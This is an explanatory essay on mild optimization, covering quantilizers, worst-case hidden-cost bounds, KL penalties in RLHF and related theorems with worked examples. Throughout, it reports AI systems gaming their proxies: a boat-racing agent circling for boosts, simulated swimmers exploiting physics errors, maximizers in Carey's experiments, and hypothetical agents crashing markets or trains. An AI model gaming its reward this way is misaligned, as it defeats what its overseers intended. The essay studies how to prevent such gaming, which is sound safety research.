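# Do worst-case cost bounds justify mild optimization?

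## Mild optimization, hidden costs and three kinds of justification

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited pressure instead of taking the top-scoring action. The term comes from AI safety research. Its best-known form is quantilization, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The agent ranks a set of ordinary, trusted actions by its own scoring and picks at random from those near the top. Taylor proved that this rule is the best response to an imaginary opponent who hides costs among the agent's options and has a fixed budget for doing so. The penalties that keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour during further training can be derived similarly.

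Results like these may give an agent a reason to hold back. Whether they do depends on assumptions about the opponent, the budget and the trusted behaviour, and on what it means for a worst-case bound to "justify" a policy.

### How a good score goes wrong

Taylor's own example is an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a research fellow, reproduces the abstract of the 2016 paper that describes this agent. Any harm to other investors would come from a score that counts only money, not from hostility. Ignoring the risk of a crash hardly matters for everyday trades, since buying a few hundred shares barely moves the market. But a more capable agent can search through strategies big enough to move the whole market,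 and if the most profitable of these happens to set off a panic, the panic doesn't lower the agent's score.

The agent's score is its *proxy utility*, g. The *hidden cost* c of an action is its proxy utility minus its true value, so the true value of an action a is g(a) − c(a). For the trader, g is profit and c is the damage from a crash. The agent cannot subtract c because its score leaves c out, and its designers may not know which strategies have a hidden cost.

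Real systems have produced less dramatic versions of the same failure. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. A program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. Simulated swimmers got free energy from errors in the physics software.

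A small error in the proxy can be enough to cause the worst outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to the setting where both trains run straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings where one train turns, and 0 to the setting where both turn and collide. An agent that agrees with people about the first three settings but values the collision at 1.0 will pass any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the cases, and will then crash the trains. More generally, they prove that in a finite world where people value some states above others but rate none as perfect, a test loose enough to allow one wrong valuation can let through an agent that drives human value to its minimum as its optimizing power grows. The proof establishes that such an agent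 exists, but not how likely training is to produce one. They take the result as a motive for designs that limit optimization pressure, and name quantilizers as an example.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, explains the appeal of quantilization with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely safe. With numbers added, this example can illustrate nearly every definition.

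Suppose the heap holds 1,000 apples, one of them rotten inside. A shopper wants a heavy apple and has weighed them all, but cannot see the rot. Weight is the proxy utility. The hidden cost, in the same units as weight, is 500 for the rotten apple and zero for the rest. A blind draw gives each apple a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked. This is the *base distribution*, γ, the trusted distribution over actions that the agent stays close to, and its average hidden cost is 0.5. Now suppose the rotten apple is also the heaviest. Taking the heaviest apple then has a hidden cost of 500, while picking at random from the heaviest hundred has an average hidden cost of 5, because the rotten apple is picked one time in a hundred.

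The shopper who draws from the heaviest hundred is a *quantilizer* with q = 0.1. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution γ, ranked by proxy utility. With q = 1 it samples from all of γ, which is *imitation*. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions γ might produce. Carey describes quantilization as interpolating between copying demonstrations and optimizing the proxy.

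The *density ratio* p(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely an action is under the agent's distribution, p, than under the base distribution, γ. It is 10 for each of the heaviest hundred apples and 0 for every other apple. The *cost budget* k is the assumed upper limit on the average hidden cost of actions drawn from γ, and for the heap it is 0.5. The shopper need not vouch for any particular apple, but someone has to vouch for the heap's average. *Embedded Agency* lists the difficulty of estimating this expected error among the weaknesses of the approach.

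A quantilizer cuts off sharply: an apple is either in the top hundred or out. A softer way of staying near γ is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method in which developers fit a score to people's ratings of a language model's answers and then train the model to score well. There the base distribution goes by the name of reference policy, and the developers subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for the agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the agent's own actions. The agent then maximizes

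$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[g(a)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\gamma),$$

where 1/β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each action's base probability by e^(βg(a)) and rescales so that the total is 1. Every action that γ allows keeps some chance, and high-scoring actions gain most.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to check by hand. A model can give three answers, with base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare answer is the worst of the three and has the top score. Working the example through for several policies gives these averages:

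| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Maximizer | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Some optimization helps here, because it moves probability from the middling answer to the good one. Too much of it moves probability on to the bad one. As the KL penalty weakens, the proxy score rises all the way down to the maximizer, so a developer who watched only that column would have no cue to stop. (The quantilizer's lead at q = 0.5 owes a good deal to the particular numbers. With q = 0.02 it gives the worst answer every time, just as the maximizer does.)

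### Where quantilization came from

LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, has an index page called *Quantilization* that lists two pieces by Taylor. The first, from 28 September 2015, presents quantilizers as the solution to a "conservative cost constraint". The second, from 9 January 2016, presents them as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. Taylor wrote the formal paper, *Quantilizers*, for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference.

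MIRI offered the proposal as an error-tolerant framework for software agents and as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. Its main suggestion for γ is to weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The utility function would then push the agent towards useful and sometimes novel plans, while γ would keep it to fairly predictable ones. In one example, a system tasked with curing cancer might score well by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live to develop cancer. However high that plan scores, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it if γ gives it very little weight.

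A standard objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer and leaving the job to it can be a very good way to meet the threshold. MIRI replied that this objection does not necessarily apply to quantilizers, because a quantilizer will rarely hand the job to a maximizer if doing so is very rare under γ. MIRI also acknowledged in the announcement that the approach depends heavily on the choice of γ, and that Taylor had already found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. LessWrong still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

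### Unknown probabilities and the worst case

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where the chooser does not. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic illustration, an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, yet would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls this preference for bets with known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

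The *maxmin rule* yields exactly these choices. It selects the option whose worst result over the *ambiguity set* is best. The ambiguity set contains everything the decision maker treats as possible without weighting it, which for the urn means every split of the 60 balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calculates that, if the prize is worth 1, the worst-case expected utility is 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow". The entry also says that the rule seems too pessimistic and describes several alternatives that give the better cases some weight.

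Hidden costs fit this mould quite well. The designer of a quantilizer assumes a limit on the total, in the form of the budget k, much as the bettor knows that 60 balls are not red. What the designer lacks is any knowledge of where the cost sits. The ambiguity set is then every cost function that is nowhere negative and averages at most k under γ, and the maxmin problem is

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{c \,\ge\, 0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]\, \le\, k}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[g(a) - c(a)].$$

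The inner minimum is a policy's *guaranteed value*, its lowest expected true value across all costs in the set. Taylor shows that some quantilizer solves this problem. Its q depends on how steeply the proxy utility rises towards the top of the ranking, relative to k.

### What a worst-case bound might justify

On the most modest reading, the claim that a worst-case bound justifies quantilization means that an inequality holds. If no hidden cost is negative, a shopper who draws at random from the heaviest hundred apples faces at most ten times the expected cost of drawing blindly from all the apples, wherever the rot is. That is true and useful, but it hardly singles out quantilization. A shopper who draws from the lightest hundred has the same guarantee, because it depends on density ratios, not on weight.

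A more demanding reading requires the policy to be the best one against a stated ambiguity set. The proxy utility then matters, which rules out drawing from the lightest hundred. Every detail of the set matters too. For instance, if hidden costs have a ceiling but the proxy may understate an action's value without limit, Carey finds that imitation or outright maximization gives the best guarantee.

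Research on policy penalties includes both exact results and lower bounds, which are easy to confuse. According to the survey of earlier work in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one proof shows that penalized training exactly solves a particular problem with adversarial rewards. Another shows only that training with a bonus for randomness maximizes a lower bound on such an objective, which guarantees a minimum but does not rule out another policy with a higher one. A KL term can also appear in more than one place. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), an adversary distorts the distribution of possible rewards, subject to a KL penalty. The coefficient on that penalty sets how cautious to be about rewards, while the usual KL coefficient in RLHF sets how far the policy may drift from its reference, and the two need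 not be equal.

The most ambitious reading is that a rational agent has reason to choose by its worst case. A proof that some policy solves a maxmin problem cannot supply this reason, because it assumes the maxmin rule. A shopper who thinks each of the 1,000 apples equally likely to be the rotten one expects a hidden cost of 0.5 from the heaviest apple, the same as from any other, and by the ordinary standard of expected utility should take the heaviest. Drawing from the top hundred makes sense for someone who suspects heavy apples in particular, or who declines to assign probabilities and looks at the worst case instead. Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people deliberately decline to assign probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open and cites critics who find no good practical reason for ambiguity aversion.

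The question is whether the theorems establish only an inequality, or also optimality against a set, or even a reason to choose by the worst case. It also matters whose reason that is. A quantilizer ranks actions by g and draws from the top. It doesn't need to represent c, k or an opponent, so it need not be averse to anything. The worst-case reasoning can belong entirely to its designer, who may want a guarantee for much the same purpose as an engineer wants a load rating for a bridge.

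## What the quantilizer theorem proves

Taylor proved in two forms that quantilizers are optimal. The 2015 form limits how many times costlier than imitation the agent may be, and the quantilizer scores highest within that limit. The 2016 form starts from the cost budget k, and the right value of q is part of the solution. Both depend on an inequality that takes one line to prove.

### The 1/q bound

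Let the agent choose from a finite list of actions, and suppose that no action is more than 1/q times as likely under its policy p as under the base distribution γ. In symbols, p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. Then for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[c] = \sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

So the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of imitation. The middle step multiplies both sides of p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q by c(a) and adds up the results. For this step, c must be nonnegative, because multiplying by a negative number would flip the inequality.

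A quantilizer meets the condition almost by construction, since every action it keeps whole has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. The action at the cut-off may need splitting. For example, if q = 0.1 and the top two actions have base probabilities of 0.06 and 0.10, the top action gets a probability of 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 and the second gets the remaining 0.4, well below the 1.0 that the condition would allow. Carey proves that the probability of the action at the cut-off never exceeds the limit set by the condition.

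At q = 0.01, for example, MIRI's theorem caps a quantilizer's expected cost at 100 times that of γ. If the costly actions have low scores, the quantilizer avoids them and does better than imitation.

Since c can be any nonnegative function, designers can use it to measure whatever harm worries them. In 2015 Taylor suggested measuring how much worse an action turns out than doing nothing, with zero for actions that turn out no worse. c could also be 1 for a trade that crashes the market and 0 for every other trade, which makes the expected cost the probability of a crash. If a trade drawn from γ has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a trade chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance. This bound holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous.

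### Why the cap has to hold for every action

A designer who wants the 1/q bound to hold for *every* nonnegative cost has to cap the density ratio for each action, even though the aim is only to limit an average. Suppose a policy p exceeds the cap on even one action a\*, so that p(a\*) > γ(a\*)/q. Let the hidden cost be 1/γ(a\*) for that action and zero for all the others. The average cost is then exactly 1 under γ but p(a\*)/γ(a\*) under p, which is more than 1/q and so breaks the bound.

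Suppose the shopper with the heap of 1,000 apples still draws from the heaviest hundred, but is twice as likely to take the heaviest apple as any other. The heaviest apple's probability is now 2/101, so its density ratio is nearly 20. The other 99 ratios fall slightly, from 10 to 9.9, but if the heaviest apple is the rotten one, the shopper's expected cost is almost 20 times that of a blind draw.

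The risk is even greater for actions that γ never produces. If γ(a\*) = 0, a hidden cost of any size on a\* adds nothing to the average cost under γ, so the expected cost of a policy that sometimes takes a\* has no upper bound. A quantilizer can find good actions that are rare under γ, but it can't take an action that has zero probability under γ.

Carey draws a further consequence for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. Any exact angle has a base probability of zero, so a policy that settles on one angle has no guarantee at all. This applies even to methods that add a bonus for imitation to the proxy utility, if they then take the single action with the highest total. (It doesn't apply in the same way to the KL-penalized policy described earlier, which remains a distribution over actions.)

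### Filling up from the top

The bound on cost has now turned into a plain limit on probabilities, and what remains of the 2015 problem is to get the highest average score within it:

$$\max_p \sum_a p(a)\,g(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le p(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}, \quad \sum_a p(a) = 1.$$

The solution is to give the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second, and so on until the probability runs out. To see why nothing beats this, take a policy that leaves a high-scoring action below its cap while giving some probability to a lower-scoring one. Moving a little probability from the lower action to the higher one raises the average score and breaks no cap. The policy was therefore not the best available. The only policies that no such move can improve are those that fill up from the top, which is to say quantilizers. (Where several actions tie at the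 cut-off, it makes no difference to the score how they share what is left.)

For a fixed q, the proxy utility matters only as a ranking, so doubling every score, or squaring scores that are all positive, doesn't change the quantilizer. This helps a designer who trusts the order of the scores more than their size. But the 2015 result doesn't show how to choose q. It assumes the designer has already decided what multiple of the base cost is tolerable, and a designer could reasonably want to know whether 10 times is cautious or reckless.

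### Letting the budget choose q

The 2016 form answers that question, at the price of a further assumption. Let f(a) be the true value of an action, which the agent doesn't know. The proxy g is an estimate of f, and the assumption is that its error is small on average under γ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\,|g(a) - f(a)|\,\big] \le k.$$

An imaginary opponent sees the agent's policy p, but not the action the agent will draw from it, and picks the worst f that fits the assumption. The agent wants the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

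The opponent never has a reason to set f above g. Doing so would use up part of the error budget and leave the agent no worse off. The problem is therefore the same as one where the opponent picks a nonnegative hidden cost c = g − f with an average of at most k under γ. (If the budget instead limited the *signed* average, so that hidden benefits could pay for hidden costs, this shortcut would fail.)

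Against a given policy, the opponent's best move is the one from the converse argument. Each unit of budget spent on action a costs the agent p(a)/γ(a), so the whole budget should go to the action with the largest density ratio. The agent's expected loss is k times that ratio, and the maxmin problem becomes

$$\max_p \left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[g(a)] - k \max_a \frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)} \right\}.$$

The objective is now the average score minus a penalty on the largest density ratio, and no longer involves the opponent. The previous argument shows that for any given value 1/q of that ratio, the quantilizer has the highest average score. So the solution is a quantilizer with the q that maximizes its average score minus k/q. Carey's proof similarly takes an arbitrary policy, assigns the hidden cost to its most overweighted action, and shows that the result is no better than what a quantilizer with the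 same largest ratio can guarantee.

There is a simple way to find the best q. Start with only the top of the ranking and widen the draw step by step. Widening lowers the average score, but it also lowers the penalty k/q, and a little calculus shows that it pays for as long as the next action's score is higher than the guaranteed value so far. At the stopping point, the guaranteed value equals the cut-off score, m, which solves

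$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(g(a) - m,\, 0)\big] = k.$$

The left side is the average amount by which actions drawn from γ score above m. When the budget is small, m is close to the top score and the quantilizer is selective, and m falls as the budget grows. Once k exceeds the average amount by which γ's actions beat the lowest score on the list, the best policy is to imitate γ. The size of the scores matters here, unlike in the 2015 result, because k is in the same units.

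Taylor also let the agent decline to act. If doing nothing is worth zero, an agent that acts with probability p has a guaranteed value of p times the quantilizer's guaranteed value. The best p is 1 when the quantilizer's guaranteed value is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the agent stops when no policy is safe enough. This assumes that doing nothing really is worth zero and does no hidden harm, which would be doubtful for a system that is already running a power grid.

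### An example with four actions

Suppose γ produces action A with probability 0.9, B with 0.09, C with 0.009 and D with 0.001. Their proxy utilities are 1, 5, 8 and 10, so the rarer actions look better. The natural values of q to compare are those where the cut-off falls between two actions:

| q | Actions it may draw | Average proxy utility | Guaranteed value, k = 0.01 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.1 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.5 |
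|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | A, B, C, D | 1.432 | 1.422 | 1.332 | **0.932** |
| 0.1 | B, C, D | 5.32 | 5.22 | **4.32** | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | C, D | 8.2 | **7.2** | −1.8 | −41.8 |
| 0.001 | D | 10 | 0 | −90 | −490 |

With k = 0.1, the best choice is q = 0.1. The agent then draws B 90% of the time, C 9% and D 1%. If the opponent put the whole budget on D, D would have a hidden cost of 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the agent's expected loss would be 1% of that, or 1. If the opponent put it on B, the hidden cost would be only about 1.11, but the agent draws B so often that its expected loss would again be 1. Putting it on A would do no harm, because the agent never draws A. The maximizer always takes D, so the opponent can turn its score of 10 into a true value of −90.

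At a tenth of that budget, k = 0.01, the best guarantee comes from q = 0.01. At k = 0.5, it comes from imitation. The best choice changes at k = 0.002, 0.032 and 0.432. Above k = 1.432, no policy has a positive guaranteed value, so an agent with Taylor's option of not acting would take it. Values of q between the four in the table never do strictly better than the best of those four. For instance, at k = 0.032, every q from 0.01 to 0.1 guarantees exactly 5.

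In this example, overestimating k lowers the guaranteed value less than underestimating it does. A designer who assumes k = 0.1 when the true value is 0.01 will choose q = 0.1 and get a guaranteed value of 5.22, when q = 0.01 would have given 7.2. A designer who assumes k = 0.01 when the true value is 0.1 will choose q = 0.01 and expect a guaranteed value of 7.2, but the actual guaranteed value will be −1.8.

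Part of the agent's guaranteed value comes from randomizing. If the agent always took the same action, its best choice would be B, which has a density ratio of about 11.1 and a guaranteed value of 3.89. Mixing in a little C and D raises the average score and lowers the largest ratio, so the guaranteed value rises to 4.32.

With 1/β = 3.56, the KL-penalized policy has a largest density ratio of about 10, the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its average proxy utility is only 2.33, compared with 5.32 for the quantilizer. The KL-penalized policy raises the odds of each action exponentially in its score, so D reaches a ratio of about 10 while B, where most of the available gain lies, reaches only about 2.4. The quantilizer raises B, C and D all to a ratio of 10. With k = 0.1, no strength of KL penalty guarantees more than about 1.45 against this opponent. A designer who worries about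 a different set of hidden costs may still have good reason to prefer the KL penalty.

### From the formula to a working agent

When q isn't too small, a designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many actions from γ, ranking them by g and picking at random from the top fraction q. This takes more computation as q shrinks, because almost all of the draws are discarded.

In a task with many steps, suppose that hidden costs attach to the situations an agent brings about and add up over time. The same algebra applies to how often each policy visits each situation, and the penalty becomes k times the largest ratio of the agent's visiting frequency to the reference policy's for any situation. But the recipe of drawing from the top fraction no longer works, because an agent can't set its visiting frequencies one by one. It may have to pass through one room to reach another. For a small task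 whose rules are fully known, linear programming can still find the guaranteed value efficiently.

For larger tasks, researchers have to estimate the ratios. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training method that does this, though its set of possible rewards differs from Taylor's. The method trains a classifier to estimate how much more often the current policy visits each situation than the reference policy does, uses the estimate to construct a worst-case reward, and updates the policy to increase that reward. The paper's theorem guarantees that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help, up to an error that depends on how accurate the estimated ratios are. This is weaker than Taylor's result, which identifies the best policy.

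Carey's experiments show how far a trained system can be from the exact quantilizer in the theorem. In one of them, the proxy utility was the score in a video pinball game, and the hidden cost was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that scores points indefinitely. That cost is never negative, so the 1/q bound applies to an exact quantilizer. Carey trained neural networks to approximate quantilizers from 380 recorded human games. The networks did better than a system trained to maximize the score, but somewhat worse than plain imitation. This is consistent with the theorem, because the networks only approximated the right distribution, from a limited sample of γ, and a policy with the best worst case may easily do worse than another policy on a particular task.

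### What the proofs take for granted

The 1/q inequality relates two probability distributions and holds for any nonnegative function. It doesn't require a budget, an opponent or an estimate of where the costs are.

However, a multiple of an unknown cost is still unknown, so the budget k matters. A tenfold increase may be acceptable if the original cost is tiny, but not if it is catastrophic. The theorem does not supply k, which has to come from evidence about γ. Carey describes the assumption as one about teaching: a good teacher may leave things out of the stated goal, but must then demonstrate them properly.

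Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. It measures performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy in hindsight. The paper proves that if every true reward and every error is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes the same thing, so whatever an agent gains in one world it loses in the other. In the paper's example, a house robot observes full reward for standing in the shower because the water has short-circuited its sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the faulty one.

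Researchers can rule out such mirror worlds in more than one way. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of states where the observed reward is wrong. They rejected a small limit on the error in every state because in cases like the shower the error is as large as it can be. Taylor's budget allows an error of any size, as long as actions drawn from γ rarely produce it. With k = 0.1, action D in the example can have a hidden cost of 100.

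The claim that a quantilizer is *optimal* also assumes the maxmin rule. A designer might instead believe that the proxy overstates every action by the same 0.1, which fits the budget of k = 0.1 exactly. If so, D has a true value of 9.9, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 5.22. A designer with that belief should build the maximizer.

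## How the answer changes with the costs allowed

By Taylor's theorem, quantilization is the best response to one ambiguity set, the hidden costs that are never negative and average at most k under γ. If the designer allows different hidden costs, the best policy is different and may be imitation, outright maximization or maximization with a KL penalty.

For example, in the previous section γ produces actions A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and their proxy utilities are 1, 5, 8 and 10. With k = 0.1, the best policy against Taylor's opponent is the quantilizer with q = 0.1. It never takes A, and its guaranteed value is 4.32.

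### When hidden benefits can pay for hidden costs

A proxy can understate an action's value as well as overstate it. The stock trader's score might leave out both the harm of a crash and the good that ordinary trades do by making it easier for others to buy and sell. Carey allows for this by limiting the *signed* average of the hidden cost under γ. A hidden benefit on one action then allows a larger hidden cost on another within the same limit.

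Suppose no hidden benefit is larger than b. Adding b to every hidden cost gives a cost that is never negative and averages at most k + b, so the 1/q bound applies to it. Taking b away again leaves a worst expected loss of

$$\frac{k+b}{q} - b.$$

Carey proves that a quantilizer is still the best policy, but the designer now has to choose q as if the budget were k + b. With b = 1, the worst loss at q = 0.1 rises from 1 to 10. The opponent gives A a hidden benefit of 1, which the agent never collects because it never takes A. This frees up 0.9 units of budget, enough to give D a hidden cost of 1,000. This quantilizer's guaranteed value drops to −4.68, while imitation still guarantees 1.33. Imitation has the higher guarantee whenever b exceeds 0.332.

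If hidden costs have a ceiling of 5 and hidden benefits have no limit, the maximizer guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. The quantilizer guarantees only 0.32, because the opponent can put the full cost of 5 on B, C and D and offset it with a hidden benefit of 0.44 on A. Carey's proof that no policy does better than both the maximizer and the imitator splits any policy into two parts. One part is a scaled-down copy of γ, as large as will fit inside the policy. The rest avoids at least one action, so the opponent can put the maximum cost on every action in it by putting a large enough benefit on the action it avoids. The guaranteed value is a weighted average of what the two parts can guarantee. The copy of γ guarantees no more than imitation does, and the rest no more than the maximizer does, so mixing them can't help. With these four actions, the maximizer guarantees more than imitation if the ceiling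 is below about 8.67, and less if it is higher.

If costs and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating γ guarantees anything. Any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. The opponent can put a huge cost on the first action and enough benefit on the second to keep the average under γ unchanged. For example, suppose an agent imitates γ except that it moves a probability of 0.001 from A to B. If A has a hidden benefit of 1,111 and B has a hidden cost of 11,111, imitation breaks even on average, while this agent loses about 12. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand.

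Taylor's 2016 assumption rules all this out, because it limits the average *size* of the error rather than the signed average. A designer could easily miss this difference by comparing γ's average score with how well its actions turned out overall. That comparison measures only the signed average, so it doesn't establish what Taylor's theorem needs.

### What Carey's agents did

Carey compared quantilizers, imitators and maximizers on three simulated tasks, with human play as the base distribution. One was the pinball game. In another, a car starts in a valley between two hills, and the goal is to reach the finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy utility is how far right the car is at each moment. In the third, the goal is for a one-legged robot to hop forward without falling, and the proxy utility is how far it leans forward at the ankle. Carey collected 901 demonstrations for the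 car and 3,835 for the hopper. Hidden benefits had no limit in these two tasks, so even an exact quantilizer would have lacked the guarantee it has in pinball.

The maximizers all gamed their proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, and the hopper leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers also beat the maximizers on both tasks. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car, as they had in pinball. Quantilization clearly beat imitation only on the hopper task, where it had no guarantee. It did so with q = 0.01, while larger values of q made little difference.

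People whose hoppers leaned forward more also tended to play better, so copying the top fraction by lean meant copying better players. Carey's worst case leaves out this correlation because it includes hidden costs that would have reversed it. In pinball, the agents' scores showed no clear trend as q fell, which suggests that the networks had not learned to pick out the higher-scoring play. The experiments are small, with five training runs per quantilizer.

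### When the highest scores are the least reliable

Taylor's budget counts a unit of error the same whichever action it falls on. In many problems, though, the estimates get worse towards the top of the ranking, where the agent has seen few similar cases. Gillen (2023), in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, adapts the maxmin problem to account for this. The agent has a probability distribution over each option's true value. The designer knows the average probability density this distribution gives to the truth for options drawn from γ, and can estimate it from data held out during training. The opponent may choose any true values consistent with that average.

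To move the true value far from the estimate, the opponent must use a lot of the allowance where the agent's distribution is narrow, but only a little where it is wide. In Gillen's numerical examples, the best policy was sometimes not a quantilizer. It favoured high estimates up to a point but excluded the very highest, which were too noisy.

The four-action example changes in a similar way if D's score is a hundred times less reliable than the others, so that a hidden cost on D uses up only a hundredth as much budget. D can now have a hidden cost of 10,000, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1, which takes D 1% of the time, could lose 100 on average. The best policy takes D about once in 10,000 draws and guarantees 4.26. Taking D so rarely lowers the average score very little, because nearly all of the quantilizer's average score came from B and C.

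### The opponent behind a KL penalty

Taylor started from a set of hidden costs and worked out the policy. For the KL penalty, researchers mostly went the other way: the penalty was already in use, and they worked out which opponent it guards against. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give the set exactly. Let d(a) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward for action a, with a negative d(a) meaning that the reward goes up. The opponent may use any d that satisfies

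$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[e^{\beta d(a)}\big] \le 1.$$

It takes two steps to see why this set produces a KL penalty. For any policy p that takes only actions γ can take,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\beta d}\big] \;\ge\; \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{\gamma}{p}\,e^{\beta d}\right] \;\ge\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[d] - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\gamma).$$

The first step rewrites an average over γ as an average over p, dropping any actions that p never takes. The second holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The left side is at most zero for every d in the set, so the agent's expected loss is at most KL(p‖γ)/β. The opponent can reach this limit by setting d(a) to ln(p(a)/γ(a))/β, which satisfies the constraint because p(a)/γ(a) averages 1 under γ. The result is therefore exact, like Taylor's. A policy's guaranteed value equals its average score minus the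 KL penalty, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective solves the maxmin problem.

For the KL-penalized policy from the previous section, with 1/β = 3.56, the opponent's best response lowers D's reward by 8.2, C's by 6.2 and B's by 3.2, and raises A's by 0.8. All four actions are then worth 1.80, which is also the policy's guaranteed value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Brekelmans and colleagues call this an indifference condition, a familiar feature of equilibria in game theory. They also trained agents in a small grid world with a reward pill and some water. On the square beside the pill, the opponent lowered the reward for stepping towards the pill and raised the reward for stepping towards the water.

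This opponent is much weaker than Taylor's against rare actions. Each action's term in the constraint can be at most 1, which gives

$$d(a) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma(a)}.$$

At 1/β = 3.56, the KL limit on the cost of D is 24.6, whereas Taylor's opponent could impose a cost of 100 with a budget of only 0.1. For an action a thousand times rarer than D, the KL limit only doubles, to about 49, while Taylor's opponent could impose a cost of 100,000. To guard against a cost of 100 on D, the designer would have to lower β below about 0.07, which makes the penalty four times as strong. The resulting policy has an average score of 1.57, hardly better than the 1.43 from imitation.

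Even then the opponent can charge D only if it raises other rewards to compensate. If d is positive somewhere and negative nowhere, e^(βd) averages more than 1 under γ, which breaks the constraint. So a hidden cost of Taylor's kind, such as damage from a crash with no hidden benefit to offset it, is never in the KL set at all, however strong the penalty. The same inequality does give a bound for such a cost c:

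$$\mathbb{E}_p[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\gamma) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\beta c}\big].$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the KL-penalized policy is still the best choice against costs for which that term is within a given limit. But the term can be very large. For a cost of 100 on D at 1/β = 3.56, it is about 75, although the average cost under γ is only 0.1. Knowing that γ is safe on average is therefore enough for a designer to use Taylor's bound, but not this one.

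### Costs with heavy tails

A hidden cost has a *heavy tail* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For such a cost, the average of e^(βc) under γ is infinite for every β, so the KL bound is useless however strong the penalty is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy utility has a heavy tail under γ, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy utility and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ at once. If the true value has a light tail, these policies achieve almost no more true value than γ, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the divergence is tiny.

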